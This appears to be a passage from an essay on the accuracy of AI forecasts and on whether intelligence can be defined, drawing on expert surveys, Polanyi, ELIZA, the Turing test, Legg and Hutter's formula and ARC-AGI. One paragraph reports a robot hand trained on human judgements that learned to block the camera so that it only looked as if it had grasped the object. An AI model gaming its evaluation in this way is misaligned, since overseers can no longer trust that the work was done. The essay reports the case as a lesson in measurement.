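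Muehlhauser found that most of the forecasts come from a few social circles, which is a more basic problem with the collection. He counted five early AI scientists, 18 futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together they account for about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts, though his four categories add up to 75, so the share may be nearer 60 per cent. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, whose contractors did the search. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts, for example in machine learning, would have collected a different set of forecasts, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from this one.

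The only survey he knows of from before 2005 supports his view. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said in 1972 when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first two groups' forecasts were too early, since nobody had built such a machine by 2022, but the largest group's forecast has not been wrong so far.

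The typical respondent's forecast was still too early. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. But the field was much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In *Life*'s unreliable article two years earlier, the more cautious AI researchers had supposedly asked for only fifteen years. In 1972, nearly three-quarters of the specialists expected to wait more than twenty. Some of them may have grown cautious only after the disappointments of the 1960s. And since nobody asked respondents how confident they were, the "more than 50" group could include both people who had thought hard about the question and people who had no real idea.

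### Thirty-two smaller forecasts

Forecasts of specific tasks are easier to check, because they can turn out to be too late as well as too early. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey, and 352 people (21 per cent) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist within 45 years.

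The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, and each respondent answered for a few of them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. In 2023 the essayist Alexander graded the results in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each task, the table compares the median date for an even chance of feasibility with the outcome he recorded.

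| Task | Expected in 2016 | Outcome by 2023 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Reached in 2019 | Right |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not reached | Too early |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 half the time | 2021 | Not reached | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Late 2021 | Not reached | Too early |
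| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2022 | Not reached | Too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | Reached in 2023 | Right |
| Write simple, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | Reached in 2021 | Too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person | 2026 | Reached in 2022 | Too late |
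| Answer questions that have no definite correct answer | 2026 | Reached in 2022 | Too late |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman | 2026 | Reached in 2022 | Too late |

Alexander counted six tasks that the experts expected too early and six that they expected too late. The exact count depends on how you treat misses of a year or less, but either way the errors don't lean strongly in one direction.

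The essay forecast is less impressive than the 2023 date suggests. That date comes from the half of respondents who gave the year by which they saw an even chance of success. The other half estimated the probability of success by a set year, and their median for 2026 was only 25 per cent. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers and reported 2026.

Levermore (2023) assessed the experts' forecasts for all 32 tasks with a Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. For example, the experts gave laundry an even chance of being feasible within five and a half years, and it wasn't, so that forecast contributes (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25. Overall they scored 0.21. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be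 feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

He then shifted all the dates to test whether more or less optimistic forecasts would have scored better. Making the waits 50% longer gave a score of about 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor gave 0.29, both worse than the real forecasts. Forecasts that are systematically too early should score better when their dates are pushed back, and these did not. Levermore warns that his verdicts are partly subjective. For instance, he marked the history essay as not yet reached shortly before Alexander counted it as reached.

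The results for each kind of task matter more than the overall average. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at coding and generating text, and slower at games and robotics. There is very little evidence for the robotics finding, because only three of the tasks needed a robot, and two of those, assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres, weren't expected until 2026.

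In 2016 the median researcher expected a machine to fold clothes at a shop assistant's speed more than four years before one could write a short sorting program. The researchers who made this mistake were machine-learning specialists, answering decades after Minsky's trouble with the blocks, and they still put the easy-looking physical job first. When asked for probabilities instead of years, they rated the two tasks almost equally likely within ten years, at 55 and 50 per cent, so even then they did not expect code to come long before laundry.

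### The same questions six years later

In 2022 Katja Grace repeated the survey, mostly with new respondents, and their forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of the tasks happened sooner than the second panel expected and none later. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by the time they did.

Programs could already do some of those tasks. Grace had kept the old list so that the surveys would match, and the new panel forecast 2027 for poker, which a program had mastered in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that already existed, and that they had misunderstood the question. But that doesn't explain the forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

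Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. If so, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas if respondents had a particular year in mind, the dates would not have changed. The median date moved three years, halfway between the two. The date for laundry moved five and a half years, from late 2021 to 2027, so its expected wait hardly changed. This habit can produce errors in both directions, because "five years away" is too early for a task that stays hard and too late for one that somebody is about to finish.

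The longest forecasts moved the other way, to earlier dates. In 2016 the experts predicted that AI would prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066 and match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, in 2051. By 2022 they had brought these dates forward to 2037 and 2027.

The same has happened with human-level AI itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that a survey in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for high-level machine intelligence then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys only a year apart. This shift is in the opposite direction from Good's forecasts in the 1960s, which moved later.

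A revision shows only that forecasters changed their minds, and they can overreact. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a fairly undemanding version of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared. It then moved later again, before moving sharply earlier in April 2022. Alexander notes that if the forecasters were right when he wrote, they had been 25 years off three years before. It is hard to see what they could have learned in between to justify both the move later and the second move earlier.

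### Forecasts for 2023 to 2026

Metaculus also ran a tournament on AI progress, with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 tournament questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had given a full range of possible values for each question, so he could check where in that range the true value fell. If forecasters were unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles, whereas a cluster near the top would mean that progress was faster than forecasters expected.

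Prieto found no bias over all the questions, because two biases roughly cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, and had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that some of the questions in the second group are very informative about AI. One, for example, concerned the total computing power of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts also weren't very accurate, and only narrowly beat chance. However, Metaculus reviewed 152 AI questions itself and found that its forecasts did clearly better than naive baselines.

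Most of the tournament's questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a more recent survey, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If enthusiasts reliably expect too much, this group should have overestimated AI's progress in 2025.

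| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
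| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench. The overestimate may only reflect faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 SWE-bench problems it audited, according to the news site The Decoder. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved every problem correctly might still have scored only about 84 per cent.

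Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which came to nearly twice the median forecast, so people don't always overestimate practical effects while underestimating test scores. Epoch AI attributes part of the gap to an outdated starting figure in the survey, but calculates that even with a current figure and growth at the top of the range people expected, the forecast would have reached only about $19 billion. Prieto's forecasters had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic about economic measures, although those measures concerned share prices more than sales.

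Surveyed experts seem to have the same trouble with benchmarks. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, said recent results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One example is mathematics, where the news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

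Well-known individuals have forecast less accurately than survey respondents, and have erred in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve public predictions about that year. Nine overestimated progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and one was correct. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another person gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The correct forecast was by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said that no single system would manage more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

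The twelve are a convenience sample, and the page notes a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect striking things. AI Impacts found the same bias in the older collection, over a much longer period. Some of the errors are also small by historical standards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The page marks this as false because a count of lines reveals little about who is doing the work. But by Anthropic's figures, its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. Even if lines are the measure, he was too early, though only by a year or so, and the figures cover only one company's code.

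*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is harder to classify. In it, AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up. The group's rough median for a "superhuman coder", a system better than a leading company's best engineer at every coding task, was 2028. Progress has been slower than in the scenario. By the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median of May 2031 for a similar milestone, an automated coder. So forecasters who follow the evidence closely were moving their dates later, while the dates in large surveys of researchers had recently moved earlier. Even after this change, Lifland expected automated coding well before the typical researcher expected high-level machine intelligence.

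### Where "too early" holds

Some AI forecasters have consistently predicted too early, but not all. The founders who published dates in the 1950s and 1960s were too early, as were most of the 1972 respondents. It is fair to say the same of the executives and enthusiasts who announce that AI will overtake people next year. The machine-learning researchers Grace surveyed did not show this pattern. Their 2016 forecasts were late about as often as early, and their 2022 forecasts were far too late. Nobody can yet say whether their dates for human-level AI are early or late.

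AI has tended to reach milestones on benchmarks, and in writing, coding and mathematics, sooner than forecasters predicted. It has taken longer than they predicted on several games and on folding laundry, though a single missed date for folding clothes is weak evidence about physical work in general.

This split is a problem for the strong claim, which depends on forecasters treating the hidden part of the work, *H*, as close to nothing. In the same 2016 survey, the same researchers allowed too little time for folding a shirt and too much for writing a sorting program. They couldn't have fully described how a person does either task. Something more specific than the lack of a definition of intelligence must have made them optimistic about the shirt, because they also lacked that definition when they made the forecast about the program.

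## Why can people recognise intelligence without being able to define it?

A shop assistant folding a shirt couldn't list every rule they follow, and neither could a programmer writing a sorting program. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and his *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. People who recognise intelligence but can't define it may also be relying on tacit knowledge.

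### Knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat. He can describe the ball, but he knows the feel of the bat only through how it helps him hit. If he turns his attention to the bat, its feel stops helping him and he misses. Similarly, when someone says the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on the movements of their lips and tongue, its meaning fades.

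People recognise a friend's face at a glance, but almost any description they could give would also fit millions of strangers. British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but Polanyi notes that even this likeness was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about.

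Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded a shock.

Polanyi argues that coaches can teach people to swim without putting the whole skill into words. He says their instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and so discovers something the coach couldn't say. The short instructions for folding a shirt rely on the same effort, which a computer running hand-written rules cannot make.

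Polanyi accepted that tacit knowledge could be made explicit. Scientists might find out how cyclists balance, and the shock syllables were easy to see once pointed out. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further, arguing that nobody could ever write out such skills as rules because everything in them depends on everything else. A butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has been pressing. But astronomers have exact equations for planets that all pull on one another, so mutual dependence doesn't rule out exact rules. Cheng's historical evidence is the failure of expert systems, which would also have failed if the rules existed but were too numerous to collect by interview. Either way, a programmer who starts writing the rules can't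 tell how many are missing.

Economists have used Polanyi's idea to explain which work computers took over. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Writing a research paper, for example, involves collecting data, doing calculations, proofreading, forming hypotheses and leading a team. Computers took over much of the first three because programmers could write out the steps, but people kept the last two because nobody knows the rules for them. Autor calls a task routine if it follows a complete set of explicit steps. Bookkeeping takes training but is largely routine, whereas telling a clever joke is not. This helps explain why computers replaced many clerks in the middle of the pay scale, but fewer managers at the top or cleaners at the bottom.

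### A concept without a checklist

In *The Concept of Intelligence* (1979), the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that people judge someone's intelligence by comparing them with an imagined, typical intelligent person. They call someone intelligent if the overall likeness is close enough. Many features count towards the likeness, such as logical ability, wit and common sense, but none is essential. Two people can therefore both be highly intelligent and have little in common.

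Neisser was applying Eleanor Rosch's work on everyday categories. Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, says that Rosch and her colleagues studied natural categories with fuzzy boundaries, whose members share no easily specified set of features. Chairs are one example. Autor points out that a narrow definition of a chair excludes stools and rocking chairs, while a broad one includes tables and countertops. Defining a chair as something suitable for sitting on doesn't help, because "suitable" then has to be defined.

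If Neisser is right, no single process makes people intelligent, so research will never find one. Researchers could still learn how people reason, remember and plan, which would help a forecaster more than a definition of intelligence.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Yale, and his colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people share a typical case of intelligence (*People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, 1980). In the first, they asked 61 people studying in a college library, 62 entering a supermarket and 63 waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, 140 experts on intelligence and a new group of lay people rated the behaviours. The lay people's ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers called practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The experts'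 clusters were verbal intelligence, problem-solving and practical intelligence. In the third, lay people judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions, and their judgements tracked how closely each description matched the typical case.

So the two groups largely agreed, although the lay people's idea of social competence included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments. Ideals of intelligence also differ between occupations and cultures. In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), Sternberg asked professors about the ideally intelligent person in their own field. Philosophers stressed following complex arguments and finding the mistakes in them, while physicists stressed precise mathematical thinking. *Human Abilities*, a review by Sternberg and James Kaufman, reports that many cultures don't share the Western emphasis on mental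 speed, and that the Confucian ideal of intelligence includes benevolence and doing what is right.

Most of the people who proposed the Dartmouth summer project had trained in mathematics. They may have pictured an intelligent machine as something like an intelligent mathematician, which would help explain why proving theorems seemed like such a large step towards building one. This is only a guess, since nobody seems to have surveyed them.

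Specialists haven't agreed on a definition either. According to a reference article from EBSCO, fourteen leading investigators gave their views on the nature of intelligence in a journal in 1921, and Sternberg and a colleague collected twenty-four more in 1986. In his preface to that collection, Sternberg (1986) admitted that psychologists "cannot even quite agree as to just what intelligence is".

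Yet people judge one another's intelligence reasonably well. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that observers who see photographs of two people can reliably tell which is more intelligent. They use many unhelpful cues, such as height and glasses, but also a useful one, eye gaze. Intelligent people tend to hold the gaze of the person they are talking to, both when speaking and when listening. Observers don't need to know which cue helps them. But the cue works only because gaze and intelligence happen to be correlated in people, so it would fail for a doll, which can hold someone's gaze indefinitely without being intelligent.

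### Moving triangles and ELIZA

People also see minds in things that have none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely as moving shapes. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased one another, fought and hid.

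Presumably none of the students believed that the triangles were alive, but ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, persuaded some people that they were dealing with a human being. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in 1966. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. A rule attached to that keyword then split the sentence up and rebuilt it as a reply. For example, a rule for "I am" could turn "I am unhappy about my job" into "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it prompted the person to go on or returned to something they had typed earlier.

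ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the understanding that the program lacked, much as Polanyi's pupil fills the gaps in a teacher's instructions.

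Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few sentences with it. He expected the impression of a human to disappear once people understood how such a program worked and "its magic crumbles away". An explanation can do this when a program's rules are short enough to explain, but nobody can yet give a similar explanation of everything a large language model does.

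### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game uses recognition in place of a definition. Its score is an exact count of how often interrogators choose wrongly, but those choices are based on impressions. Relying on impressions lets interrogators ask about anything, including abilities that nobody would have thought to put in a definition, but whatever misleads interrogators also affects the score.

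Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version of the Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The interrogators were students and paid online volunteers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the person.

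| Machine | Instructions | Taken for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | No character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its original kind of script | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No character | 21% |

If interrogators had been guessing, each machine would have scored about 50 per cent. They chose GPT-4.5 playing a character over the real person almost three times in four. Even without a character, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed Turing's 30 per cent mark, about 25 years after the date he predicted. An earlier model might have passed too if somebody had run the same test sooner.

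Telling GPT-4.5 to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang doubled its score without making it any better at solving problems. The interrogators mostly made small talk, so the test depended heavily on whether the machine resembled someone they might meet online. The result is weak evidence of how the model would do on Turing's harder test, in which interrogators could ask anything.

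ELIZA, a program almost sixty years old, did about as well as GPT-4o, which could do far more, so its score is a useful check on the others. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too unhelpful to be a modern chatbot. Their reasoning was sensible given what they knew about chatbots, but it had nothing to do with intelligence.

### Why recognition misleads about machines

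People can recognise intelligence in one another without defining it largely because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who does one difficult thing well will probably do others well too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' results in different subjects. The correlation between classics and French was 0.83, and between classics and mathematics it was 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. His sample was small, and later researchers who tested many more people have usually found weaker correlations between mental tests, but almost always positive ones.

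Machines don't have to follow this pattern, because engineers can build one ability without the others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have followed a children's story, although any person who played chess that well could.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that 1,000 people and 1,000 programs each try to solve a hard logic puzzle and to follow the plot of a long novel.

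| | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle | 200 | 200 |
| Follow the novel | 500 | 100 |
| Do both | 180 | 20 |
| Chance that one which solves the puzzle can follow the novel | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that one which cannot follow the novel can solve the puzzle | 4% | 20% |

Of the people who solve the puzzle, 90 per cent can follow the novel, compared with 50 per cent of the people as a whole. Among the programs, the figure is 10 per cent whether or not they solve the puzzle. An observer who sees a program solve it and judges the program as if it were a person will therefore put its chance of following the novel at 90 per cent, which is nine times too high.

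Suppose a job requires the puzzle-solving skill and nine other skills, each with the same figures as following the novel. A person who solves the puzzle will have 8.1 of the nine others on average, but a program will have 0.9. The observer expects about one skill to be missing when about eight are. In the arithmetic of the first section, the forecaster's guess at the hidden work, *h*, is far below the true amount, *H*. This provides part of the psychological explanation needed for the strong claim, that forecasts tend to be too early. People can make this mistake without believing that intelligence is simple, just by treating a machine's success as they would a person's.

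The same habit can also make people too pessimistic. In the example, only 4 per cent of the people who can't follow the novel can solve the puzzle, but 20 per cent of the programs can. An observer who sees that a program can't follow the novel, and judges it as if it were a person, will underestimate its chance of solving the puzzle by a factor of five. People may have dismissed language models too quickly in this way after seeing them make mistakes that no competent adult would make. This would fit the mixed record of forecasts for specific tasks, but nobody has shown that the habit caused the forecasting errors.

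Language models are more like people in this respect than older programs were. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in performance. A good score on one written test is therefore good evidence that a language model will do well on similar ones. But the leaderboards contained only language tests, so the result doesn't show that a model that does well on them could also run an office for a week.

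### Learning without a stated rule

The argument from the missing definition was strongest when programmers had to write every rule. Machine learning lets them avoid this. To teach a network to recognise chairs, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled "chair" or "not a chair", which people can do without defining a chair. The network turns each picture into an answer using weights like the perceptron's, but many more of them. A training program compares the answers with the labels and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network can classify new pictures.

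Polanyi had described human teaching in similar terms. A teacher who can't define something points to instances of it, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. Autor thinks AI has now overturned the old limit that computers could do only what people understood explicitly. But he writes that "computers now know more than they can tell us". When a machine learns a rule, people don't necessarily learn it too, because the rule remains spread across the machine's weights.

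People can also teach a machine an action by recognising good attempts instead of defining them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula that scores backflips, but easy to see which of two attempts is better. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each, a separate neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot trained to get high scores from that network. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time.

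Researchers can therefore build a machine without first defining the ability they want it to have, provided there are enough examples of that ability or someone can judge the machine's attempts. Text and computer code exist in enormous quantities, which probably helps explain why machines learned to write both sooner than many researchers expected.

The change also made a forecasting rule less useful. When programmers had to write out every step, Autor's distinction between routine and other tasks gave a fair idea of what computers would do next. By 2022 he found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could, and he thought the distinction now gave fewer clear predictions about which tasks would come next.

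Learning from examples doesn't solve the problem of measurement either. In a related experiment, researchers at OpenAI used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluator could recognise a grasp in ordinary life, but from that camera angle the trick looked the same. More judgements from the same angle would have rewarded the trick again. To find out whether the hand had learned to grasp, the researchers needed a check that didn't depend on how it looked, such as whether the object rose with the hand.

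## What do exact definitions of intelligence capture, and what do they leave out?

A formal definition of intelligence is meant to provide, for intelligence as a whole, the kind of check that the robot hand needed. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argue that without a more precise definition, people trying to build general intelligence cannot reliably measure their progress. This is close to the third step of the argument from the missing definition. If they are right, forecasters with a good enough definition should be able to measure how far AI still has to go.

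### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions by psychologists and other experts, and concluded that most of them amount to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

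Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
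- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average is impossible and some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. The four numbers don't rule out 58, and people reject it only because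 the formula is needlessly complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula captures flexibility, a large part of the everyday idea of intelligence. Deep Blue would score very low because it does well at chess and nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. The crude program couldn't learn to press two buttons alternately, since it keeps no record of its last move. But it would learn something in a great many environments, whereas Deep Blue would be useless even at chess if the rules changed.

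Nobody can compute the score, because nobody can compute K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a researcher would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. A short program that has been running for a year might still print the right description. So a researcher who finds a program that works knows that K is no larger than its length, but not whether a shorter one would work. Legg and Veness call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer given more time can get closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

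Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test already used such a measure. It asks for the next letter in sequences of calculated complexity, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people who took it got plausible scores. But the sequences don't respond to anything the test-taker does, so the C-Test covers much less than the definition.

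The weights are a more serious problem than the computing. Suppose there are only two environments, and that on the chosen reference computer the first takes 2 bits to describe and the second takes 3. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/8. On another computer, whose programming language suits the second environment better, the first takes 3 bits and the second takes 2, so the weights are swapped.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/4 |
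|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2375 | 0.1375 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.2625 |

For agent A, the first score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8. By this measure, A is slightly more intelligent than B with the original weights, but B is nearly twice as intelligent as A with the swapped weights. Only the language for describing the agents' environments has changed; they behave as before.

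Legg and Hutter regard K as nearly independent of the reference computer. Any such computer can run another's programs through a translator program, so switching computers adds at most the translator's length to K. This fixed addition hardly matters when descriptions are very long. But the weight halves with each additional bit of K, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

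Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. They constructed one that gives a very large weight to a single peculiar environment. That environment gives normal rewards as long as the agent sticks to a certain routine, and no rewards after the first departure. An agent that follows the routine can then score close to the maximum, however foolish the routine is. The same method can give a near-minimum score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

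An obvious repair is to require a natural reference computer, without such contrived shortcuts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that some standard computer can imitate the reference computer with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In practice, people would probably reject a computer that ranked agents absurdly, so the exact definition would rest on the kind of intuitive judgement it was meant to replace.

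Even with a sensible reference computer, most real tasks get almost no weight. If a kitchen takes 1,000 bits more to describe than noughts and crosses, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. An agent's success in that kitchen would have almost no effect on its score. A defender could reply that an agent that learns well in simple environments would probably learn to work in a kitchen too. That may be true, but the score doesn't test that prediction.

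AIXI also shows how little a definition can help a forecaster. It specifies not only what would count as success but exactly how an ideal agent would choose every action. But it depends on quantities that no computer can calculate, so engineers can't build it or say how much work separates their machines from it.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

A person might become decent at chess after a few hundred games, while a program might need millions, or might get its strategy from a programmer. A test of skill alone can't distinguish these cases. So in 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on this idea. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

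The foundation's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses 135 small games instead. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim, so the player has to experiment.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a machine's score on each level of a game is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, where h is the number of moves a good human player made and a is the number the machine made. If the person took 10 moves and the machine took 100, the machine scores 1 per cent, so trial and error lowers the score sharply. The amount of computing between moves does not affect the score.

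People can solve all the games, as ARC Prize points out, but an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100 per cent, because the "good human player" in the formula is the second best of ten people who tried the game for the first time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

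| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (at the March 2026 launch) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

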